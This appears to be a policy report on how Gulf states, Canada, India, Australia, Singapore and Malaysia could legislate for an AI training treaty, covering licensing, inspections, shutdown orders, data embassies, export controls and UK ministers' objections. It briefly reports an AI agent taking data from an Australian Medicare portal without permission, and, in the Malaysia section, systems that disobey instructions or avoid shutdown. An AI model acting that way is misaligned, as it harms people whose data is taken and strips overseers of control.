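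4. *Inspection.* Inspectors from the authority and the treaty body may enter any registered site, including one that belongs to the state or to a member of a ruling family. The government can't refuse entry by calling a site military. It may use a procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention called managed access, under which the host covers equipment that has nothing to do with the inspection but must still let inspectors answer the question they came with.

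5. *Shutdown.* The authority can order an operator to halt a run within an hour. The operator must be able to stop one customer's work without cutting power to the whole building. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said that Stargate UAE will eventually be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to advanced AI, according to The Straits Times. No minister would willingly switch all of that off to stop one training run. The decree also protects an operator that obeys from being sued by its customer.

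6. *Penalties.* The decree itself sets the penalties, so that they apply even if the regulations are late. Unlicensed training is a crime for the managers responsible, and the authority can seal the chips involved for up to a year. State-owned companies have no exemption.

7. *Conduct abroad.* The licensing rule covers nationals and companies that train models or supply chips for training in other countries. The UAE needs explicit wording here, because under its penal code a citizen can normally be tried for an offence abroad only if the act is also a crime where it took place. A licence from another treaty party counts as a local one, so Qai would not need Qatari permission for a run that Britain had licensed at Drax.

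8. *The authority.* One body grants the licences and deals with the treaty organisation. Its head serves a fixed term and may not hold a post or a financial interest in a developer, a data-centre company or a fund that invests in them. It sends every declaration, licence and refusal to the treaty body at the same time as it informs the company, and the decree lets it include confidential information.

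The last article would be the hardest for a ruler to accept, and it might not be enough. A fixed term gives an official little protection where the ruler can change the law by decree. The duty to send copies abroad is harder to evade quietly, because the treaty body would notice if the documents stopped arriving. A ruler could repeal that duty too, but other governments would see this and could respond, for instance by withdrawing the country's certification under a scheme like the one Trager and colleagues proposed.

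In Saudi Arabia, the communications regulator could run the register and a new body could issue the licences. SDAIA should probably do neither, because it has built a large model itself. The UAE's new AI authority has a milder conflict of interest, because it has to promote the digital economy. The UAE's nuclear regulator, a separate body that began with experienced foreign staff, would be a better model than the Data Office. All three countries would need to recruit abroad, because many of the local engineers who understand large AI clusters work for G42, Humain or their partners.

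A light treaty would require less legislation. Most of the testing and reporting would fall to the countries where the developers have their headquarters, so a Gulf decree could leave out licences and shutdown orders. It would still have to make operators report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model from their machines, and make local developers like the Technology Innovation Institute submit their largest models for testing.

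MIRI's draft would require the same eight articles, with far lower thresholds, a ban on the largest training runs and limits on research. A ruler could probably decree all of this faster than any parliament could pass it, but the UAE's record with its data-protection law suggests the country would struggle to meet the draft's 120-day deadline for registering chips.

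## Who answers for a foreign company's data centre?

A Gulf state could decree that every large training run in the country needs a licence, but many of the developers would be American. If the Gulf state and the United States had both joined the treaty, each government might assume that the other was supervising those developers' runs.

This could happen at Stargate UAE. G42 is building the site for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Suppose OpenAI trains a model there that exceeds the treaty's threshold. An Emirati company owns the data centre, and its chips came from the United States under American export rules. The engineers who start the run and the managers who will decide whether to release the model are in San Francisco.

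### Territory, nationality and control

International law lets a state regulate private conduct on several grounds, and a treaty can attach its duties to any of them.

A state may regulate what happens on its territory, whoever does it. Under this principle the UAE would owe the duty, because the chips run in Abu Dhabi. But the engineers who start and adjust the run are in San Francisco, on American territory, and many states prosecute offences committed only partly within their borders. If a treaty made each party responsible for "training on its territory", both governments could claim jurisdiction over the run, or both could deny responsibility for it.

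A state may also regulate its nationals abroad. The International Court of Justice held in the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970 that a company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, whoever owns its shares. The United States would then answer for OpenAI and the UAE for G42. An American developer could cheaply shift responsibility to the UAE by setting up an Emirati subsidiary to carry out the training run. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to extend their criminal law abroad only to individuals who are their nationals. An AI treaty that copied this wording would cover an American engineer in Abu Dhabi but not the company that employed him.

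The remaining basis for holding a state responsible is control. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids a party to permit banned activity in any place under its control, which would include a military base abroad. American chip export rules apply a similar idea to companies, treating a firm as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the firm itself is. At Stargate UAE, control is divided, since OpenAI can end a run with a command and G42 can cut the power.

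Whichever ground a treaty uses, a state's right to make rules for people abroad does not include a right to enforce them there. The Permanent Court of International Justice said so in the *Lotus* case of 1927. Each government can therefore obtain only part of the evidence on its own, because an American inspector needs Emirati permission to enter the data centre and an Emirati official can't compel anyone in San Francisco to answer questions.

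Neither country would currently license the run, because neither has a national law that requires a licence. California's law requires OpenAI to publish its safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get permission.

### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

A data embassy makes it harder to divide responsibility, because foreign law applies inside the building. Estonia and Luxembourg made the first such agreement in 2017, ten years after cyberattacks on Estonia. Estonia keeps copies of its population and land registers in a Luxembourg data centre, with protections modelled on those for diplomats (ComplexDiscovery, *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper*, 2026).

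The host country's law applies in an ordinary embassy, although the host's police can't enter without permission. The draft Global AI Hub Law, which Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published on 14 April 2025, goes further by letting another country's law govern what is in a data centre. A "hub" can be a whole data centre or a physically separate and clearly marked part of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025).

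| Hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies | What Saudi authorities may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | That government's, under a bilateral agreement | Enter in an emergency |
| Extended | A company, for itself or its customers | The guest country's, under a bilateral agreement | Approve the operator; enter in an emergency, unless otherwise agreed |
| Virtual | An approved provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia | For customers' content, that of the customer's home country | Help enforce foreign orders; act against harmful hosting |

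A private hub would be the hardest case for a treaty body. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) notes that the guest government's staff, premises and equipment could have immunities like those of diplomats. Saudi Arabia might promise the guest government that nobody could enter the hub, then promise the treaty body access to every data centre in the kingdom. If the guest government stayed outside the treaty, Saudi Arabia would have to break one of these promises.

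An American developer would be more likely to use an extended hub, which would require one agreement between the two governments and another between the operator and the Saudi authority. American law would then apply to the training run. Federal law requires no licence, so the developer would not need one from anyone. The operator's activities outside the hub would stay under Saudi law unless the kingdom exempted them, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025).

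In a virtual hub, the foreign country has exclusive jurisdiction over "customer content", which includes software and data the customer stores or processes there, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. That description would cover a half-trained model but not the chips, so Saudi Arabia could probably still require a provider such as Humain to register its chips, record who used them and refuse to serve an unlicensed developer. It would have a weaker claim to inspect the training code.

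Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law leaves the authorities some powers over foreign companies' data centres, but they are poorly suited to controlling AI training. The government could enter a hub in emergencies such as fires, floods or cybersecurity threats, according to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*. An unlicensed training run is not obviously an emergency. In a virtual hub, officials could also act if they reasonably believed the hosting could be a harmful act against the kingdom or another state. A dangerous training run might qualify, but the draft does not require anyone to report it to them.

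The Council of Ministers could also end an arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty. Customers of a virtual hub would then have 120 days to move their data, during which the law would continue to apply. A 200-megawatt site that can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 12 days could complete ten in that time.

The hubs could help a treaty if the guest country had strong AI law. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons suggested that the EU's AI Act could apply in a hub without any complicated procedure. A French developer there would then have more duties than Saudi law now imposes on anyone. Under the draft, Saudi authorities would help enforce binding orders from the customer's home country. Most countries do this only after a long request through diplomatic or judicial channels. Saudi Arabia has to approve each foreign state whose law can apply in a virtual hub, so it could limit approval to treaty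 parties that license frontier training.

The Saudi draft law is not in force, according to CMS's guide to Saudi AI law. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) also omits it from a July 2026 list of new Saudi instruments on AI and data, but this is weak evidence because the list covers only a few months. If the government adopts the law, it will take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Because the law is still a draft, the government has time to add an exception for treaty inspections before any foreign government signs a hub agreement that would need renegotiating.

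### The UAE's data embassies and free zones

The UAE has pursued data embassies through a company, G42, and through talks with individual governments. In January 2026 G42 launched a "Digital Embassies" framework, under which a country's legal authority is supposed to cover its data and software even when they are hosted abroad (Middle East AI News, *G42 introduces framework for cross-border sovereign AI*). G42 has been trying to sell the idea to foreign governments (Semafor, *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments*, 2026).

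G42 can promise customers that it will follow their country's rules, but only the UAE can exempt them from Emirati law, by statute or by an agreement with the other state. The UAE began discussing such an agreement with India that month. India's foreign secretary called data embassies a new concept for his government and said the two countries might have to work out a regulatory framework, according to The Tribune's *India, UAE to explore possibility of establishing digital embassies*. EnterpriseAM later listed jurisdiction and access rights among the questions the two countries still had to settle.

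The UAE's free zones already have separate rules, but some federal law still applies in them. Two of them, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), are financial free zones with their own courts and their own civil and commercial law. ADGM applies English common law directly. A federal law of 2004 exempts both zones from federal civil and commercial law but not from federal criminal law.

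If a UAE federal decree made unlicensed training a crime, the offence would apply in Abu Dhabi Global Market as it would elsewhere in the country. A company there might still argue that the decree's rules on registering chips or keeping records were commercial law and did not bind it. The decree could prevent this argument with a sentence that expressly includes the free zones, as the UAE's nuclear law does.

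ADGM covers two islands in the city of Abu Dhabi, and the AI campus is on the mainland, so a training run there would be outside the zone. ADGM matters more as a place to register companies. A developer's subsidiary registered there is an Emirati company, so the UAE would be responsible for it on the basis of nationality. The developer and the data-centre owner might also choose English law and ADGM's courts for their contract. That would determine who pays if the chips fail, but a contract can't release either company from a licensing law.

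### Could American export conditions do the job?

The United States already imposes rules on some of these sites by controlling chip exports. In November 2025 it approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called the requirements a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish them.

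Agreements with G42 add further checks. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024 came with an assurance agreement covering cybersecurity, export controls and responsible AI. The agreement gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). G42 is also piloting a system that would show American partners in real time who is using its American chips. The system tracks every workload on the cluster cryptographically, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

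These arrangements have advantages over a Gulf decree. The American government has experienced export-control officials, including one posted to the UAE. Because G42 needs more chips, a threat to withhold them could influence it more than a fine from a regulator that answers to the brother of G42's owner. The monitoring system could also provide much of the evidence a treaty body would want, if it recorded how much computation each customer used and the body could see the results.

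But the US government designed the conditions to keep chips away from China, and they regulate who uses the chips far more closely than what anyone trains on them. If each of Humain's 35,000 chips performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days. No published condition requires Humain or its customers to seek approval before starting a training run of that size.

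The conditions can also disappear without the host state's consent. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that some buyers in the UAE no longer need a licence for advanced chips. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
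- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Other companies in the UAE and buyers in Saudi Arabia still need licences. The approved companies remain subject to general American rules against forbidden uses and users. But the security conditions attached to earlier licences, including limits on remote access from China, no longer apply to them, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). If the UAE had been relying on those conditions to meet a treaty duty, the American decision would have immediately put it in breach.

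Gulf rulers can change their own laws just as quickly, but a treaty party that repealed its licensing decree would break a promise to every other party. The United States can relax its export rules without breaking any promise to them. Those rules also serve other American goals. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that an earlier round of approvals went only to American companies, after the UAE had promised investments in the United States. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced the July rule, it noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its investment commitments.

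To keep its approval after April 2027, G42 must "become" American or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define what becoming American means. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's summary of a Bloomberg report. Under the *Barcelona Traction* rule, the sale alone would not change G42's nationality. Under a test of control, however, the United States might become responsible for a data centre in Abu Dhabi even though its chips had not moved.

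Export conditions would work better as a supplement to local law. The United States could withhold chips from a host country with no working regulator, and could also require buyers to obey the treaty's rules. Neither measure would do much about chips already installed, since they keep working after a supplier stops selling new ones.

### Clauses for a shared site

Space law offers a model for data centres that involve several countries. Under the 1972 convention on liability for damage by space objects, a "launching state" is any state that launches an object, arranges its launch, or has its territory or facilities used for the launch. Several states can qualify for the same launch. Each is liable to the victim for the full damage, and they can divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

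An AI treaty could use the same approach, with six clauses for training runs above its threshold:

1. *Shared responsibility.* A party answers for a run if any of the chips are on its territory, if the developer or its parent company is incorporated or has its headquarters there, or if people there direct the run. Each responsible party must make sure that the run has a licence.

2. *Division of work.* The developer's home state grants the licence, and the host state checks the chips and carries out stop orders. If the home state is outside the treaty or has no licensing law, the host grants the licence itself. That would put the UAE in charge of licensing OpenAI's run today. If the host is outside the treaty, the home state may license the run only once the host has agreed in writing to admit inspectors.

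3. *No exempt places.* The duties apply in free zones, data embassies and state-owned sites. Parties amend older agreements that conflict with this and send the treaty body a copy of every data-embassy agreement.

4. *Access to content.* Foreign jurisdiction over a customer's data does not prevent an inspection of its training code or delay a stop order. When a host ends a data-embassy agreement, the customer may use the transition period to move its data but not to train models.

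5. *Evidence.* Each authority collects records and answers from people in its own country when another responsible party asks, within 48 hours in urgent cases. Ordinary requests for legal assistance can take months.

6. *Export conditions.* A supplier state may write the treaty's rules into its chip licences. It publishes those conditions and warns the treaty body before relaxing them. A host can't use them as a substitute for its own law.

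Gulf states could put the third and fourth clauses into their own laws before any treaty exists. The second would be the hardest to negotiate, because the UAE would have to act on American licensing decisions and the United States would have to let Emirati officials halt an American company's work. The two governments might also disagree about whether a run was dangerous, so the safer rule would be to let either stop it and require both to agree before it resumed. A host could abuse that power in a dispute over rent or investment, so the developer would need a quick appeal to somebody outside both governments, such as a panel that the treaty body appoints.

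## Which other possible hosts would start without a law?

The rules for a shared site work only if each country involved has a law to apply. Canada, India, Australia, Singapore and Malaysia all have AI data centres or want more of them, and none had a frontier AI statute at the start of December 2026. Australia has promised to introduce one in 2027 and Malaysia is drafting a broader AI law. The other three rely on voluntary rules and on laws written for other purposes.

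### Canada

Canada has one well-known developer, Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, and a testing institute that opened in November 2024. The government also plans a public AI supercomputer and in September 2026 was about to name the organisation that would build it, as McLauchlan reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026).

In Canada, developers can sign a voluntary code from 2023. The government's one attempt at a general AI law was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a privacy bill introduced in June 2022. The act would have let a minister order a company to stop using or offering a "high-impact" system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, said he would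 put less emphasis on regulation.

Canada's nearest substitute for a frontier AI law is Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026. The government introduced it because voluntary action had not kept up with online harms, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* reports that the bill would create a Digital Safety Commission with powers to inspect companies and order them to comply. Fines could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, which for Alphabet would be about US$12 billion. But the bill covers a chatbot only if it can simulate a sustained relationship with a user, such as friendship or therapy, according to the Western Standard, a Canadian news site. The commission would have no authority over a model in training.

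Canada is more ambitious abroad. Solomon and the prime minister, Mark Carney, have been promoting a "global technology stability board", according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). If such a board asked Canada to halt a training run, no Canadian law would let the government order the developer to stop.

### India

India has developers of smaller models and is attracting large data centres. In October 2025 Google announced that it would spend about $15 billion over five years on an AI centre in Visakhapatnam. The government has also set up a safety institute that works through a network of universities.

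In November 2025 India published governance guidelines to encourage responsible use of AI (Hill 2025). The guidelines concluded that existing laws could deal with most risks and that India did not yet need a separate AI law. The government appears not to have proposed one since. Individual MPs have introduced AI bills, but Parliament last passed a private member's bill in 1970.

India already has a rule close to something a treaty would need. Since 2022 its cyber-security agency has required data centres and cloud companies to record who their customers are, how long they rent and why, and to keep those records for five years. Companies must also report cyber incidents within six hours. If the agency also required them to record how many chips each customer used, officials could estimate the size of a training run, as they could under the decree outlined for the Gulf.

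Foreign inspections would be harder to negotiate with India. It never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it opens only the reactors it classes as civilian to international inspection. It might want to divide its data centres into civilian and military ones in the same way, and a developer could then train a model at a military site that inspectors may not enter.

### Australia

Australia's plans became much firmer after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. On 18 June 2026 the agent took information without permission from a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. It is unclear whether this broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). According to Protiviti's *Australian government federal budget 2026-27 cyber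 investment* (2026), companies in Australia already have to report ransom payments to hackers within 72 hours, but this incident involved no ransom.

Until this year Australia's government relied on existing laws and regulators, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* sets out. In July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised national AI standards, with legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. On 10 November he added to the plan a regulator and binding duties for every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. Developers would have to secure their models during development and use, manage serious risks and quickly report incidents, including behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. They would also have to accept independent evaluations and publish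 their safety frameworks, according to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The country's AI Safety Institute, which has begun testing frontier systems, would carry out the evaluations.

If Parliament passes this plan, Australia will have a frontier AI statute that meets most of the terms of a light treaty. To meet a licensing treaty, the law would also need a compute threshold, because the government defines frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge. Like Japan's planned amendment, the law might also miss companies that train models in Australia only for customers abroad. That gap could matter soon, because Albanese wants large training data centres, according to MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026).

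The Australian government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it would punish a developer whose model does harm if the developer did not take reasonable steps to stop it. That would suit the Medicare case, but a treaty's training limits need an offence that a company commits before any harm occurs.

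Australia's most useful law for now is the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. Owners of critical assets must report serious cyber incidents, and as a last resort the government can direct an owner's response or step in itself. But a data centre counts as critical mainly because it serves government or other critical businesses, so one that only trained models for a foreign developer might fall outside the Act. *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, a submission on the 2024 amendments, proposed naming AI systems and models in the definition.

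### Singapore

Singapore has a testing institute, many regional headquarters and more than a gigawatt of data centres, but little land or spare electricity for more. It approved almost no new data centres between 2019 and 2022.

Singapore has issued voluntary frameworks since 2019, most recently one in January 2026 for AI agents, and offers companies free software for testing their systems. The government has preferred this approach to a general AI law.

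Singapore's strength is trade control. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act regulates exports, goods in transit and electronic transfers of listed technology. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, rather than with illegally exporting chips, for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore enforces export controls that many countries have agreed on, but the government says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral restrictions. A treaty that listed AI chips would therefore give Singapore's customs officers a much more direct reason to stop a shipment.

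### Malaysia

Much of the growth that Singapore had no room for went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. The research firm DC Byte estimated that Johor's data-centre capacity grew from almost nothing in 2019 to about 1.6 gigawatts in late 2024, counting sites still planned or under construction. Many of the customers are American or Chinese.

Malaysia published voluntary AI guidelines in 2024 and is drafting an AI Governance Bill, which would cover developers, companies that deploy AI and the whole life cycle of a system, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, expects to introduce the bill by the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026).

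Gobind has linked the bill to loss of control. On 28 October he told parliament about systems that disobey instructions or avoid shutdown, citing reports from Anthropic, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. In November he said the bill would introduce incident reporting and that the government was developing a national AI safety institute, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). But the risks he described that day mostly concerned users, such as children who become emotionally dependent on chatbots. A law focused on users would not cover training runs for customers abroad unless it defined developers to include anyone who trains a model on Malaysian chips and imposed duties on the owners of those chips.

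Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to export advanced American AI chips or move them through the country. Chips that stay in Johor don't need this permit. A state committee vets applications to build data centres, but it considers water and electricity, not what the customers will train.

### What they could use now

| Country | Powers that existing law could partly supply | First power to create |
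|---|---|---|
| Canada | 6, through export permits for technology | 2, a licence for training |
| India | 3, through customer records and incident reports | 2, a licence for training |
| Australia | 3 and 5, through critical-infrastructure law | 2, a licence for training |
| Singapore | 6, through trade controls | 3, a register of chips and large runs |
| Malaysia | 6, through export permits for chips | 3, a register of chips and large runs |

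The right-hand column assumes a licensing treaty. Singapore and Malaysia mostly house chips for companies based elsewhere, so they would need declarations of who was training what before a licence could have much effect. The others would need declarations too, but India has begun work on them, Australia plans to require incident reports, and Canada knows who its few large developers are.

Four of the five are federations, and in three of them a treaty expands the national parliament's powers. Article 253 of India's constitution lets Parliament pass any law needed to carry out a treaty, even on subjects that normally belong to the states. Australia's High Court reached a similar result in the *Tasmanian Dam* case of 1983. Malaysia's Parliament may legislate on most state matters to carry out a treaty after consulting the states, which would help with data centres because the states control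 land.

Canada is the exception. In the *Labour Conventions* case of 1937, its highest court at the time held that the federal government can sign a treaty on a provincial subject but cannot carry it out without the provinces. Courts would probably uphold a federal ban on unlicensed training as criminal law. Detailed federal rules for data centres would be easier to challenge, and according to McLauchlan, Solomon has said that provincial regulators can make stronger rules for them.

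### Does a country with no frontier AI need the full law?

All five countries have, or will soon have, enough chips to need most of the seven powers. Many other states have no frontier developer or large data centre. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states like these were the most likely to join and never legislate. An AI treaty that required each of them to pass a statute as long as Britain's would probably have the same result. But if it required nothing of them, developers could move there to avoid the rules.

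The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. For states with very little of this material, a small quantities protocol suspends most of the detailed rules in their inspection agreements. To qualify, a state must have no nuclear material in a reactor or similar facility and must stay below set limits, such as one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined and ten tonnes of natural uranium. About 100 states have such a protocol.

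The original version, from the 1970s, suspended both the opening report on a state's nuclear material and the inspections that could have shown whether the state really had so little. The IAEA therefore had to rely on what the government told it. In 2005 the agency's board called this a weakness and changed the standard text. States now have to submit the opening report, accept inspections and tell the agency as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. Any state with an existing or planned facility no longer qualifies.

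The board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one, so each had to agree to the change. Saudi Arabia kept its original protocol while it built a small research reactor in Riyadh, and gave up the protocol only at the end of 2024.

An AI treaty could count a country as "small" if all the AI chips on its territory, working together, would need more than a year to reach the treaty's training threshold. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow about 800 H100s, which draw roughly one megawatt, so Qatar would not qualify if MEEZA's 3.6 megawatts went to AI. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow only about 80 chips, which a single university might own, so a strict treaty could excuse far fewer countries.

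A country in the lighter tier would still have four duties:

- pass a short law that makes unlicensed training above the threshold a crime, wherever its nationals do it, and lets an official order a stop
- name a national authority, which could be one official in an existing ministry
- declare its AI chips every year and let inspectors check the declaration
- tell the treaty body as soon as anyone plans a data centre that would take the country over the limit

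The short law need not provide for a licensing office, a testing institute or permanent monitoring. It would have few clauses, so the treaty body could supply a model text that needed little change.

This tier would need faster warnings than the nuclear one. A reactor takes years to build, but in 2024 xAI got 100,000 chips running in Memphis in 122 days. In the example of the late declaration, 20,000 chips crossed the threshold on day 15. A company could install that many, train a model and remove them between two yearly declarations. Both the company and the government should therefore have to give notice, and nobody should be able to switch on a large site until the country has brought the full law into force.

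The treaty body would also need evidence from sources other than the host. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so exporting countries could report every large shipment to a country in the lighter tier, and inspectors could compare those reports with the country's declaration. Smuggled chips would not appear in the reports, as the Singapore case suggests, but a large site would still need a lot of electricity and cooling.

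To avoid the IAEA's trouble with old protocols, the parties could put the conditions for the lighter tier in an annex that they can amend for everyone at once by vote. Some small states would object to being bound by future rules they had not agreed to. The treaty could let them refuse a change if they then took on the full set of duties.

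## Should a state legislate before there is a treaty?

Australia plans to pass a frontier AI statute in 2027, whether or not governments have agreed on a treaty by then. British ministers would rather wait, for reasons that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. Most of the other host states could make the same argument, since they too rely on models built by American and Chinese companies.

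### Reynolds's argument

Reynolds opposed a law to slow down frontier AI, and also a law to make developers submit their models for independent testing. Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, quotes him at length. His argument has four parts:

1. The most advanced models come from the United States first, and from China some time later.
2. Controlling them is therefore "not something any one country could pass a law for".
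3. A country that tries may lose access to the newest models.
4. Losing them would be "counterproductive", because Britain needs the technology to deal with the risks.

He is right about where the models come from, and no British law could slow the whole industry. He is also right that passing a law does not make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). But a law can still be useful. Through compulsory testing, the government would learn what a model can do before criminals have it, and licensing would cover training runs on British chips.

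Britain also needs the models. Smith notes that in October somebody used OpenAI's tools to find a weakness in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Defenders without such tools would find weaknesses later than attackers who had them.

The prediction that Britain would lose its access if it passed a law is doubtful, and whether it holds depends on what the law requires. A duty to submit models for testing before sale gives a developer some reason to avoid British customers, but a licence requirement for training runs in Britain does not, because a company that trains in Texas can sell to British customers without a licence. The requirement might discourage companies from building data centres in Britain, but that is a separate loss from access. Reynolds's argument therefore applies mainly to the testing duties of a light treaty.

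Other parts of the government have been less definite. In September a spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing framework would always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The same month, Narayan (2026) wrote to the Commons business committee that "the full range of potential interventions" was still under consideration.

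### How often do models reach Britain late?

The best numbers on delayed releases come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The study covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each release with its American launch and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of the releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

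Smith cites the 7% as evidence that regulation is already delaying British access, but that figure includes delays from every cause. Of the 68 cases across the two markets, the researchers tentatively blame regulation for 56 and attribute nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. If the British cases followed the same pattern, regulation delayed or kept out about 22 releases in eight years, less than 6% of the total.

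None of this measures the effect of a frontier AI statute, because Britain did not have one. The main barrier was data-protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months when the data ended, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026).

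The reasons are also uncertain, because a company that isn't ready to launch may prefer to blame a regulator, and outsiders can't easily check. Reynolds is worried about the best models, but the percentages give a minor release the same weight as the best model in the world. Britain never had to wait for a model that ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could build on the model from the first day.

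The EU had more delays than Britain, though their data-protection laws are broadly the same. This is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Delays also became rarer over time. If uncertainty causes much of the delay, a government could prevent some of it by publishing its tests and deadlines well before any duty takes effect.

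Companies sometimes withdraw products because of a national law. In August 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new act. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access. But Sam Altman, who said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU over the AI Act, took it back within days.

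Meta faced a continuing expense, and Apple faced a demand that would have weakened its product. A test that the leading developers already allow AISI to carry out would be a much smaller burden, so they would have less reason to leave. A long delay before launch, or a power to forbid the launch, would be more likely to drive them away.

### The American order of June 2026

Britain lost access to two leading models in June 2026 without passing any law. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, according to *Who pulls the plug* (2026) by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed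 the order through export controls and that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions. Reports suggested that the Trump administration would not listen to Britain (Chandler 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (statement reproduced in Willison 2026).

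A country can therefore avoid regulating AI and still lose access to the models. The GovAI researchers think American national-security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. But the episode also supports Reynolds's argument, because it shows how quickly Washington could punish a country whose law it disliked. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Britain would be much safer from such punishment if the United States had accepted the same duties in a treaty.

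### Would a regulator cost AISI its early access?

British officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator, according to a Guardian report summarised in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). If a bad test result could lead to a fine or a postponed launch, a company might send its model later or not at all.

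Narayan defended the voluntary arrangement to MPs in July, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had a legal right to test models before release. He said Britain was the only one of those countries with early access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which it had earned through expertise rather than statute. But he called the access "very tenuous" and did not rule out giving it a legal basis.

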